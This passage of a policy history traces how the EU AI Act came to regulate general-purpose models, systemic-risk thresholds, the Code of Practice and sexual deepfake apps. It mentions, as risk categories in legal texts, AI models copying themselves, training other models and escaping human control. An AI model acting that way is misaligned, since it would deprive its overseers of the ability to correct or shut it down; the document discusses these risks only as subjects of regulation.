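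The Council's Slovenian draft also mentioned "generative AI systems" that produce text, video or images, a year before ChatGPT made the term familiar.

### France brings the models in

Others soon sought changes to the article. *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2022, listed general-purpose systems first among its ten topics. Several governments sent comments. In Parliament, Axel Voss included a version of FLI's definition in his first draft opinion for the legal affairs committee, and other committees suggested their own rules.

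In May, FLI published a complete set of draft articles. Providers of any general-purpose system would have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks, register the system in the EU database and have it checked by an outside body. These duties would apply even if no one used the system for a high-risk purpose.

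On 13 May, the French presidency deleted Slovenia's article and proposed Articles 4a to 4c. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) explains the change as a way to better balance obligations between the makers of general-purpose systems and the companies that use them in high-risk products. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) recorded the reversal.

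Under Article 4a, general-purpose systems were subject only to Article 4b and the Act's bans and transparency rules. Article 4b applied to any system that customers might use as, or inside, a high-risk system. Its provider had to manage risks, check its data, write technical documentation and instructions, and make the system accurate and secure. The provider also had to check its own compliance, register the system in the EU database and keep the documents available for ten years. It had to give companies like SAP the information they needed, but could protect its trade secrets. The French drafters left out the high-risk requirements for logging and human oversight, presumably because these make most sense once somebody has chosen a use for the system.

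They dealt with intended purpose in a single sentence, under which providers of general-purpose systems should read any mention of a system's intended purpose in the requirements as its possible high-risk uses. This kept the bill's structure and let the rules cover a model like GPT-3.

But under Article 4c, a provider could easily avoid Article 4b by explicitly excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had good reason to expect misuse. France also exempted small and medium-sized companies altogether, which can have up to 249 employees under the EU's definition.

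FLI's draft and the French one appeared in the same month and used the same article numbers. This isn't evidence that one copied the other, because FLI had heard that the presidency was considering moving the subject to Article 4a. The two texts also differ a good deal. The French draft relied on self-assessment, where FLI wanted an outside check, and tied all its requirements to possible high-risk use. By mid-May 2022, lawmakers had usable wording for both a strict version and a mild one.

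### The Czech text, finished twelve days too early

Czechia took over the Council presidency in July 2022 and produced three more compromise drafts before its final version. Ambassadors examined that version on 18 November and agreed unanimously to send it to ministers without changes, according to the Council of the European Union. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the text as the Council's general approach on 6 December. Governments had therefore agreed on the text twelve days before ChatGPT's release, although the ministers' vote came "around the same time" as ChatGPT's rise, as Uuk's 2026 article says of the general approach.

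The Czech presidency kept the French articles but postponed their effect. General-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses would now have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on logs and oversight. These requirements would apply only after the Commission had adopted an implementing act, a detailed set of rules that needs the backing of a committee of national officials. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the law entered into force to do this, and would first have to hold a consultation and assess the impact. It could adjust each requirement to what was technically feasible. The presidency stressed that this arrangement gave member states the final say.

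Governments had therefore agreed that the makers of general-purpose systems should have duties, but had left the content of those duties for later. The Czech drafters also narrowed the exemption slightly by requiring a provider to exclude "all" high-risk uses. The French wording had said "any", which a lawyer might have argued was satisfied by excluding one.

This text would have placed few duties on OpenAI for a chatbot like ChatGPT. Article 4b would not have applied if OpenAI had, in good faith, ruled out hiring, lending and every other high-risk use in its terms. OpenAI would mainly have had to make clear to users that they were dealing with a machine, as the Commission had proposed in 2021, and to act if it learned of misuse. The text would not have protected a company misled by false answers or an author whose books OpenAI had used for training.

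### What Parliament added in 2023

When the Council finished its text, Parliament was still negotiating. According to the Council's note of 25 November 2022, the lead committees were expected to vote in the first quarter of 2023. Gstrein and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The committees voted on 11 May and the full Parliament on 14 June.

The two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, first tried to fit ChatGPT into the existing scheme. Politico reported that in February, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, they proposed adding AI that generates complex text without human oversight to the high-risk list. Voss and others objected that this would catch many harmless activities, and Parliament did not adopt the idea. The proposal shows how strong the original approach of listing uses still was.

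Parliament's solution was to regulate the model separately. Its amendments, published in the EU's Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), include a new Article 28b on foundation models, which Parliament defined as models trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. Providers, including those of open-source models, would have to comply before making a model available, whether or not anyone planned a high-risk use.

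Under Article 28b, the provider had to

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, before and during development, and document the risks that remained,
- use only datasets that it had checked for suitability and bias,
- test the model throughout its development, with independent experts involved in the evaluation,
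- record and limit energy use,
- write documentation for the companies that build on the model, and
- register the model in the EU database.

The tests had to cover performance, safety, cybersecurity and "corrigibility", which AI safety researchers use to mean a system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off. The concern about control, which the expert group had nearly deleted in 2019, had returned in a legal text, but only as this one word.

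Providers of generative models would also have to tell people that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Parliament also corrected the rule on transferring responsibility. A company that modified a general-purpose system so heavily that it became high-risk would now count as the provider, and the original developer would have to give it documentation and technical help.

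Members adopted the whole package by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary, records.

### What ChatGPT can have caused

Several ideas in Parliament's text were older than ChatGPT. The table gives the earliest source for each main element among the texts described so far.

| Element | Earliest text | Older than ChatGPT? |
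|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI as a separate legal category | Slovenian draft, November 2021 | Yes |
| Binding duties for the system's developer | French draft and FLI's draft, May 2022 | Yes |
| Duty to inform companies that build on the system | French draft, May 2022 | Yes |
| Registration in the EU database | French draft and FLI's draft, May 2022 | Yes |
| Duties that apply without any high-risk use | FLI's draft, May 2022 | Yes, but in no Council draft |
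| Outside scrutiny | FLI's draft, May 2022 | Yes, but in no Council draft |
| Energy records for models | Parliament, June 2023 | Probably not |
| Safeguards against illegal output | Parliament, June 2023 | Probably not |
| Public summary of copyrighted training material | Parliament, June 2023 | Probably not |

The last three answers are uncertain because members of Parliament tabled more than 3,000 amendments in 2022, and some may have contained early versions of these duties.

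The copyright summary is the rule most likely to have resulted from the new chatbots and image generators. Reuters described it as part of a preliminary deal at the end of April 2023, after some members had first wanted to ban training on copyrighted material. Even for this rule, ChatGPT was not the only cause, since illustrators had been protesting against image generators since the summer of 2022.

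ChatGPT probably had its largest effect on the idea that developers should have duties regardless of how customers used their models. That idea had existed as draft law for more than a year, and no Council presidency had taken it up, but in the first half of 2023 it gained a majority in Parliament. The dates support Uuk's view that ChatGPT made a known problem politically impossible to ignore.

Gstrein and colleagues go further, calling Parliament's position the first draft to take full account of the developments around general-purpose AI. That is fair if the stress is on "full". The Council's text already covered such systems, but ChatGPT's popularity made its approach look inadequate before anyone could apply it.

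Without ChatGPT, the final law would probably still have had an article on general-purpose AI. It might have looked like the Czech presidency's version, with duties tied to high-risk use and details left to the Commission. During 2022 the Council increasingly put off the hard decisions, and nothing in the drafts suggests that governments were about to stop doing so.

This matches Birkland's findings on disasters, because organised groups already had proposals for regulating general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute's page *EU AI Act* lists a civil society letter on the subject from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

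### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The letter called on governments to impose a pause if companies would not agree to one. It also called for new regulators, outside audits, and for authorities to track very capable systems and large stocks of computing power.

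Twelve members of Parliament who were working on the AI Act, including Benifei and Tudorache, replied with an open letter on 17 April. They found some of FLI's statements alarmist but shared its central message that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They asked von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to call a world summit on the subject, and promised to use the AI Act to set rules for powerful general-purpose systems.

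The idea behind Article 28b cannot have come from FLI's letter. Euractiv reported on 14 March, eight days before the letter, that Benifei and Tudorache had circulated a draft with obligations for general-purpose AI, including testing by outside auditors. The letter may have made it easier to win over hesitant colleagues in the following weeks, and the negotiators' reply shows that they took it seriously.

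Some supporters of these rules had different reasons from FLI's. That spring, the heads of the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation argued for covering general-purpose AI, as quoted in Mozilla's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. Amba Kak of AI Now wanted the models scrutinized throughout the product's life and accused industry of trying to hold off regulation. Mark Surman of Mozilla warned against being distracted by hype and pointed out that people would use ChatGPT in healthcare and banking. People who feared runaway AI and people who found that fear a distraction were asking for the same article. This must have helped the negotiators, who did not have to decide which group was right about the danger.

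### Did Parliament's view of AI change?

Punctuated-equilibrium theory predicts a change of policy image before a large change in policy. If ChatGPT changed the image of AI from a product that can be safe or unsafe to a source of danger in itself, the way Parliament talked about AI should show some sign of this.

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer looked for such changes in a study published in *Government Information Quarterly* in 2026. They examined parliamentary documents from 2020, before the Commission's proposal, to 2024, when the law was adopted. They analysed the documents as policy narratives, meaning stories with heroes, beneficiaries and a recommended solution. CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works, summarises the study in *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It reports that the narratives stayed remarkably stable and that even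 ChatGPT had little effect on them. Parliament kept presenting AI as something that politicians can govern well and kept calling for coordinated regulation.

Another study suggests more change. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, Suter and colleagues tracked debates about AI in the European Parliament, the US Congress and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland. They used software to group the debates by topic, and two people then sorted the topics into themes. Golpayegani and colleagues read this work as part of a wider finding that policy paid more attention to AI literacy and ethical awareness after ChatGPT. The two results are compatible, because a parliament can take up new topics and still tell the same kind of story about them.

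Goldmann and Plümer's result counts against the claim that ChatGPT transformed Parliament's idea of AI, but it is weaker evidence against a narrower claim about Article 28b. The documents they studied cover topics from border surveillance to global competition, so a few negotiators working on one article could have changed their minds without leaving much trace. A belief that AI can be governed also gives lawmakers a reason to add rules when a new kind of AI appears, so holding on to that belief might even have made the change easier.

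The narrower claim rests on a comparison of clauses. The Council's drafters treated a general-purpose system as risky because someone might use it in hiring or policing. Article 28b required the provider to look for risks to society during development, before the model had any customers. A majority of Parliament had voted for this different understanding of where the danger comes from by June 2023, but FLI had written it into its draft articles thirteen months earlier. The image of general-purpose AI did change in the legal text. Most members who voted for the package may not have thought about that change, since Article 28b was one of several hundred amendments.

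### A jump on top of a slope

The tests of each theory give mixed results. The incremental account explains most of the path from 2021 to the end of 2022. Each presidency reworked the previous draft, and the French version reused requirements that the Commission had written for high-risk systems. The reversal from exemption to regulation was in principle the biggest change, yet it took less than six months and no obvious shock caused it.

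It explains the next step less well. Parliament's proposed duties on data, documentation and quality management adapted existing tools, but the copyright summary and the safeguards against illegal output had no precedent in the Council's drafts. The main versions came roughly six months apart both before and after ChatGPT, but the last went much further than the others.

This fell short of a full punctuation in Baumgartner and Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory. Under that theory, opponents of the old policy would look for a new venue, but here they did not. Parliament took its turn because EU procedure gave it one, and the same two committees and two lead negotiators had been in charge since before ChatGPT. A stable arrangement would also follow a full punctuation, but the Council and Parliament still disagreed about the basis of the rules.

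Kingdon's framework fits this case best. By the spring of 2023, anyone online could see the problem, draft articles had been circulating for a year, and Benifei and Tudorache had the authority to put together a majority. The framework does not explain why the Council's position was so different, and timing explains that better than any theory. Ministers from the same 27 countries had watched ChatGPT spread through their own offices, but their officials had finished the Council's text in November 2022. At the first trilogue on 14 June 2023, the Council's negotiators were defending an article that their governments had agreed before ChatGPT was released to the public.

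## Systemic risk: written in during autumn 2023

The Council and Parliament entered the trilogues in June 2023 without special rules for the most powerful AI models. The Council's position covered general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, and Parliament's Article 28b covered every foundation model, regardless of capability. The agreement of 9 December created a separate class for models "with systemic risk", a numerical test for which models belong in it, and extra duties for their providers. Officials wrote nearly all of this in under eight weeks.

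### October: "very capable foundation models"

In a Council of the European Union note of 17 October, the Spanish presidency suggested extra duties for "very capable foundation models", meaning models whose abilities go beyond the state of the art and which people may not yet fully understand. It said such models could create "systemic risk" and gave two examples: large-scale danger to life or public health, and harm to democracy through mass disinformation.

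Nobody had a reliable way to measure how capable a model was, so the presidency proposed using the computing power spent on training as a stand-in. Engineers count this in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and a company knows roughly how much it has used. The presidency wanted a threshold that matched the best models expected in 2024 and 2025, but did not propose a figure. It admitted that the method rested on very recent research that covered only language models.

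A provider whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the AI Office, a new supervisory body inside the Commission. The provider could then argue that the model was not very capable. The Office could also add a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from scientists.

Before release, outside testers would have to attack the model regularly to find its weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. The Office would vet these testers and receive their results. The provider would also need a system for assessing and reducing risks, and independent auditors would check the provider's compliance after release.

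The presidency suggested a second test for finished products such as chatbots, based on their number of users. A general-purpose system would count as "used at scale" once it had 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Both numbers were in square brackets, which in EU drafts means they are open to negotiation. Under this plan, OpenAI might have had duties for GPT-4 because of its training and separate duties for ChatGPT because of its popularity.

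After the trilogue of 24 October, a deal on these lines seemed close, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The presidency followed with a draft on 5 November. The main dispute was then over who should define the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself.

### The breakdown of 10 November

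The talks stalled a few days later. At a technical meeting, France, Germany and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early. Taylor Wessing dates the meeting to 9 November, but *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) gives 10 November, a Friday. The later date fits what Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser, told IAPP the following Wednesday. He said that on leaving the room "last Friday" he would have given the law a 10% chance at best, but by the interview he thought the odds were even.

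The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper, which became public around 18 November. They objected to imposing "un-tested norms" on foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Companies would publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails. Bareis, a researcher in Karlsruhe, answered that a code without outside checks or penalties amounts to a statement of lofty principles. He also warned that the proposal would shift compliance costs from a few large developers to the thousands of small firms and public agencies that build on their models.

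The governments' argument was better than its critics acknowledged. The presidency had conceded that the compute test was new and rested on one kind of model. Opponents of the top tier also called it a "regulation within regulation" that broke with the Act's principle of judging AI by its use, which the Commission had adopted in 2021 and the Council had kept in 2022. The press's description of a sudden U-turn is fair if you compare the three governments' position with the mood of late October, but they had moved much less from the position they had adopted a year earlier.

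They also had commercial motives. Mistral, a French company founded in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks, and France hoped it would build a European rival to ChatGPT. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and argued publicly that Parliament's rules would in effect ban European language models. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had recently raised $500 million for its own models.

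Oddly, these companies' governments fought a tier that, as Taylor Wessing notes, would mainly have applied to non-European firms. Mistral had 18 employees and was far from the frontier. Its managers may have expected to reach it, or may have disliked the basic duties for all models, especially those on copyright. The documents do not show whether either was the reason.

American companies were lobbying too. *Byte by byte*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate influence in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI that year, 185 of them with industry. Microsoft seems to have known about the top tier before the public did. In a paper dated 13 October,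 four days before the presidency's note, it advised governments to regulate only the most capable class of models.

These counts are good evidence of unequal access, but they reveal little about what happened in November. The group collected the parliamentary data on 12 October, and 225 of the 277 meetings took place before Parliament adopted its position in June. The companies' requests had mixed results. Google asked negotiators to reject the top tier, but they kept it. Microsoft wanted to remove Parliament's references to independent experts, and the US government had suggested that such experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The adopted article on the most powerful models does not mention independent experts.

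Supporters of binding rules wrote letters of their own. On 28 November, AI experts told the German government that a weakened or failed AI Act "would be regarded as a historic failure". Parliament's negotiators had more leverage because they could refuse the whole law, but they were short of time. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two lead negotiators, told IAPP that Parliament regarded 6 December as "the last date".

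### The compromise of 28 November

On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise that kept the top tier, replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", and relied heavily on codes of practice. Taylor Wessing judged it significantly softer than earlier drafts. Negotiators discussed it two days later, and the presidency sent governments its own version on 28 November.

This text from the Council of the European Union is the first of the official drafts described here to formally define systemic risk. The risk had to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have the potential to seriously harm products, capital, services or society as a whole, including national security and public health. These were capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. In October the presidency had written of models that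 go beyond the state of the art, which, read strictly, would have excluded the leading models of the time.

A provider could enter the class in two main ways. The law would presume high-impact capabilities if training had used more than 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. It would presume a significant effect on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to the model. The October note had applied the 10,000 figure to products like ChatGPT, but officials now applied it to the models underlying them and dropped the figure of 45 million end users.

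Providers in the class had four duties. They had to

- help the Commission to prepare codes of practice,
- assess and reduce systemic risks,
- report serious incidents, and
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

The presidency's new proposal dropped the vetted testers and independent auditors that were in the October text. The most likely reason is the revolt of the three governments, since it came between the two texts and the presidency now advertised its proposal as containing "only very limited obligations". The proposal would have required every provider of a general-purpose model, large or small, to evaluate the model with standard tests, a duty that was later narrowed.

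### 6 December: ten times lower

The final trilogue began on 6 December. A draft of that date, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, published by the think tank Open Future, shows how the text had changed in eight days. The compute threshold was now 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the earlier figure. Meeting the user test no longer put a model in the class automatically, but was one of the factors the Commission would weigh in deciding whether to designate an individual model.

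Negotiators also restored part of what they had dropped in November. Providers in the class would have to conduct and document adversarial testing, attacking their own model to find weaknesses, but would not have to let outsiders do it. Risk assessment now covered dangers arising during development as well as after release, and the definition of systemic risk now mentioned fundamental rights. At the same time, possibly in exchange, negotiators limited the duty to evaluate models to the top class.

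| | 17 October | 28 November | 6 December | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Level of the best models expected in 2024–25 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| User test | Products with 10,000 business users or 45 million end users | Models with 10,000 EU business users | A factor in designation | A factor in designation |
| Testing by attack | Vetted outside testers | No duty | Provider's duty | Provider's duty |
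| Independent audits | Yes | No | No | No |
| A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Depends on a figure not yet set | In only through its users or a decision by the authorities | Presumed in | Presumed in |

The model in the last row shows the effect of lowering the compute line. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips need about 35 days to reach 3 × 10^25. On 28 November this was 30% of the line. With 4,000 business customers in the EU, the model's provider would probably have had only the basic duties, but with 12,000 the model would have been in the class, however modest its abilities. On 6 December the model was at three times the line, so the number of customers no longer mattered.

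Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered the best-known model of the day. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no model then on sale. The December text was looser for some models, however. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and sold to 15,000 EU businesses would have been classed as posing systemic risk automatically under the November draft, but under the December text this requires a decision by the Commission.

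Officials may have taken the 10^26 figure from the executive order on AI that US President Joe Biden signed on 30 October, which used the same number as a reporting threshold. None of the drafts explains the move to 10^25, but a tenfold change within eight days looks more like the result of bargaining than of new research.

### The adopted articles

Lawmakers kept the December numbers. According to *Article 51*, the European Commission's web page with the current legal text, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception.

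The count is cumulative and, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, includes the main training run, the generation of artificial training data and later fine-tuning. A company that uses 0.9 × 10^25 floating-point operations for the main run and 0.2 × 10^25 for the rest exceeds the 10^25 threshold.

The same recital shows a sign of hurried drafting. It still describes a significant impact on the market "due to its reach" as an independent ground for putting a model in the systemic-risk class, although Article 51 has no such ground. The drafters seem to have left the sentence in when they moved the user test to the annex.

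*Article 55* requires providers of these models to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against intruders. The December draft had also required providers to track energy use. The final law kept this duty only in the documentation rules for general-purpose models.

Companies may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The presidency had proposed a voluntary code of conduct on 17 October, a month before the French, German and Italian paper, though the paper probably enlarged the code's role. The three governments had asked for codes instead of legal duties, whereas the law imposes duties and uses codes to explain how to meet them.

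Negotiators also chose how the threshold could be changed. The presidency had wanted implementing acts, which give national officials a say. Parliament preferred delegated acts, which the Commission adopts alone unless Parliament or the Council objects, and the final text uses them. Under the law, the Commission is supposed to adjust the threshold as hardware and methods improve. In the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, it was still 10^25.

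The outcome only partly fits the prediction, drawn from Downs's cycle, that late rules get narrower. The requirement for independent audits disappeared, and model evaluation ended up applying to only a few companies. But in the last week, when the costs were better known than ever, the compute threshold changed to cover more models.

### Words from elsewhere

The 6 December draft also had a long explanatory recital listing the risks lawmakers had in mind. Much of the list came from the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code that the G7 governments published on 30 October.

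| Risk | G7 code, October 2023 | EU draft recital, 6 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Easier "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | The same phrase, also without a comma after "design" |
| Cyberattacks | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", with a reminder that defenders can use such abilities too | The same phrase, without the reminder |
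| Self-replication | Models "making copies of themselves" or "training other models" | The same phrases |
| Chain reactions | Harm to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" | The same phrase |
| Loss of control | Not on the list | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

The EU's drafters copied quickly. They dropped the word "which" while rearranging the G7's sentence on cyberattacks, and the adopted law still contains the phrase "the ways in vulnerability discovery". The G7's own items on weapons, cyberattacks, tool use and self-replication closely follow the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023. Part of the EU's list of dangers therefore comes from a text that the main American developers had already accepted.

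The phrase on control came from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at another summit, the British government's AI Safety Summit, on 1 November 2023. The worry that the Commission's expert group had cut from its guidelines in 2019 entered EU law in ten words that governments had agreed on five weeks earlier.

Lawyers made few changes to the list before adoption. The draft had mentioned the spread of "illegal, false, discriminatory, or otherwise harmful content". The European Commission's *Recital 110* omits "otherwise harmful" content, the vaguest category.

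The concept of systemic risk has a different source, the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to assess and reduce the systemic risks that arise from the design, use and misuse of their services. These duties began to apply to the first large platforms in late August 2023, so the officials who wrote the October note had a working example.

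The presidency did not explain its figure of 45 million end users, but the figure almost certainly came from the platform law, which uses the same number. The presidency did acknowledge basing the vetted red-teamers on that law's "trusted flaggers", expert organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must treat as a priority. The November text added a recital on how the two laws fit together. If a company builds a model into a very large platform, complying with the platform law should normally satisfy the AI Act too, unless the model creates significant systemic risks that the platform law does not cover.

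The AI Act's negotiators changed the concept of systemic risk after borrowing it from the Digital Services Act, which applies it to services that a great many people use. In October they had a test for chatbots based on the number of users, and in November a smaller version for models. By December the number of users was only a factor in the Commission's decisions, and the main test was what a model could do.

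### Why text could enter so late

Most of this wording was in neither Parliament's nor the Council's position, but negotiators accepted it in the last days of the talks. They could do so partly because both positions included articles on general-purpose AI, so the subject was already open to negotiation.

It also helped that France, Germany and Italy, which wanted to keep foundation models out of the law, had just endorsed a list of risks those models might pose. They did so as members of the G7, and the EU also takes part in its meetings. The three governments could still argue against binding duties, but it would have been hard for them to claim the risks were invented. Brando Benifei, Parliament's other lead negotiator, told IAPP that the EU was watching the American order, the British summit and the G7 code. He wanted Europe to put forward its own approach.

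The list was also in a recital, which imposes no duty, so governments had little reason to spend scarce negotiating time on it. The drafters still gave the list a way to affect practice. The codes of practice had to identify "the type and nature of the systemic risks", and the AI Office had to take international approaches into account.

This is close to what Kingdon's framework predicts, since the wording existed before the opportunity came. But most of the preparatory work had happened outside Brussels, among American companies and summit diplomats, and officials imported the result. The framework fits less well in that the drafts do not show which policy entrepreneur, if any, inserted the list. The threshold of 10^25 also fits less well, because it seems to have been settled in days, although researchers had discussed compute as a measure for some time.

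Hemesath's point about uncertainty may explain why negotiators accepted a test that its own drafters had called provisional. Nobody could measure the risk and the law might collapse, but the figure at least made clear who was covered. The European Commission's power to designate other models made the crude number easier to accept. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission's set of questions and answers, points out that models below the state of the art could also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach.

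### The risk list in the Code of Practice

The law left it to a code of practice to decide what companies should examine in detail. The AI Office appointed independent experts to write it, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, a signatory of the 2023 pause letter, chaired one of the working groups. The experts finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties began.

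They disagreed with many participants about which risks should take priority. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, compares the successive drafts. The first, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks. The second, a month later, required companies to deal with risks such as nuclear weapons and loss of human oversight, but made risks to infrastructure, public security and fundamental rights "additional risks for consideration".

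Critics objected that the Act has no such ranking. Its definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights alongside public health and safety, and its recital lists discrimination alongside weapons. Under the draft, a company could have chosen not to consider large-scale discrimination. In March 2025 the experts renamed the second group, whose members were now only "for potential consideration" when a company chose which systemic risks to assess. The new name made the group sound even more optional, and critics accused the experts of putting corporate interests before human rights.

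The final Code has a narrower list and a general procedure. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) explains, providers identify systemic risks in two ways. They must always include four named risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats,
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down,
- help with cyberattacks, and
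- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

For everything else, they follow a set procedure to decide whether the model poses a systemic risk. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the material they have to consider, which includes major accidents, threats to critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that might help to make a pathogen and might also write worse job references for women. It must analyse the biological weapons risk and cannot dismiss it as irrelevant. It has to estimate the risk's likelihood and severity, then add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a cycle that the company repeats until every identified risk passes. For the biased references, the company first has to decide whether the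 problem is systemic. If it concludes, with reasons, that it is not, it does not have to start the cycle for that problem.

Torchio and Goodger write that the final Code no longer distinguishes between systemic risks, and they welcome this. This is true of the labels, but the Code also lists four risks that companies may never leave out, which is hard to reconcile with their claim. They also ask the AI Office to add discrimination to the Code by name at the next review, due by 2027, which suggests that the Code still treats named risks differently.

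Some experts also objected that the Code went beyond what the Act allows. Companies resisted strict rules on safety and copyright, with support from representatives of the US administration. Campaigners complained that the drafters had held separate workshops with model developers. The Act gives some basis for this, since it invites providers to take part in drawing up codes but leaves civil society to "support the process".

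The drafters also removed protections for whistleblowers. Torchio and Goodger consider this serious because companies have to hand over their full risk reports only when they release a model. The Act itself covers risks that arise during development, but a regulator could learn of a dangerous ability after the point when it could most easily have acted. The Code does require outside evaluation of new models unless they are similarly safe to ones that already comply. This is a weaker version of the requirement for vetted testers that governments struck out in November 2023.

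Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. By August 2025, 26 companies had signed at least part of the Code, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, get access to a model or order its recall began on 2 August 2026.

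The 2021 proposal focused more on discrimination than on loss of control. Now, providers of the most powerful models who follow the Code must always assess loss of control, but they must assess discrimination by those models only if they judge it to be a systemic risk.

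## Sexual deepfake apps: missed in 2024, banned in 2026

In the autumn of 2023, while negotiators were writing rules for the most capable models, people were using much simpler AI to make fake nude pictures of classmates and colleagues. The resulting law required such pictures to be labelled but did not ban the software that made them. Almost two years after the Act entered into force, lawmakers amended it to ban that software. They reached agreement about four months after a scandal over such pictures, while most of the concerns described so far took years to get into the law.

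### What the apps do, and what people knew by 2023

A "nudification" app turns an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The software marks and deletes the area covered by clothing, and an image-generating model fills the gap with a body that fits the pose and skin tone. Viewers usually can't tell that the body is fake, and the person in the photo may never learn that the picture exists.

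Sexual deepfake apps were already known to cause harm when the Commission proposed the AI Act. DeepNude, an app that made fake nudes and worked only on pictures of women, appeared in June 2019, and its developer withdrew it within days of the first press reports. That year Deeptrace, a company that detected deepfakes, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornography made without consent. In 2020 the company, renamed Sensity, found that users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram had made fake nudes of at least 100,000 women. The analysis firm Graphika later estimated that nudification sites had 24 million visitors in September 2023.

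That same month, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo, some as young as 11, reported that boys had used their social media photos to make nude images of them. Spain held the Council presidency at the time, so its officials were leading the AI Act talks on behalf of EU governments. The 2024 Act still did not ban the apps that make such images, which suggests that a vivid harm is not enough to get a ban into a law.

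### A label in one law and a crime in another

The 2021 proposal treated deepfakes as a problem of deception, so it required them to be labelled. The adopted Act kept that approach. A company that published a fake nude picture and labelled it as AI-generated would have met its duty under the Act, though the label would do little for the person in the picture.

None of the three institutions' negotiating positions contained a ban on sexual deepfake apps. Among those in charge, Parliament's two lead negotiators probably came closest in April 2022, when they suggested high-risk requirements for deepfakes of real people, but their reason was the potential to deceive. One of the thousands of amendments that members tabled that year may well have proposed a ban, but if so, no institution adopted it.

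One likely reason is that separate EU laws dealt with sexual images. In March 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on violence against women, which Parliament and the Council adopted in May 2024, a week before the Council's final vote on the AI Act. It requires member states to criminalise publishing intimate images without consent, including faked scenes of sexual activity, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Governments have until June 2027 to pass the national laws needed to carry it out. Another directive had covered child sexual abuse material, including realistic computer-made images, since 2011.

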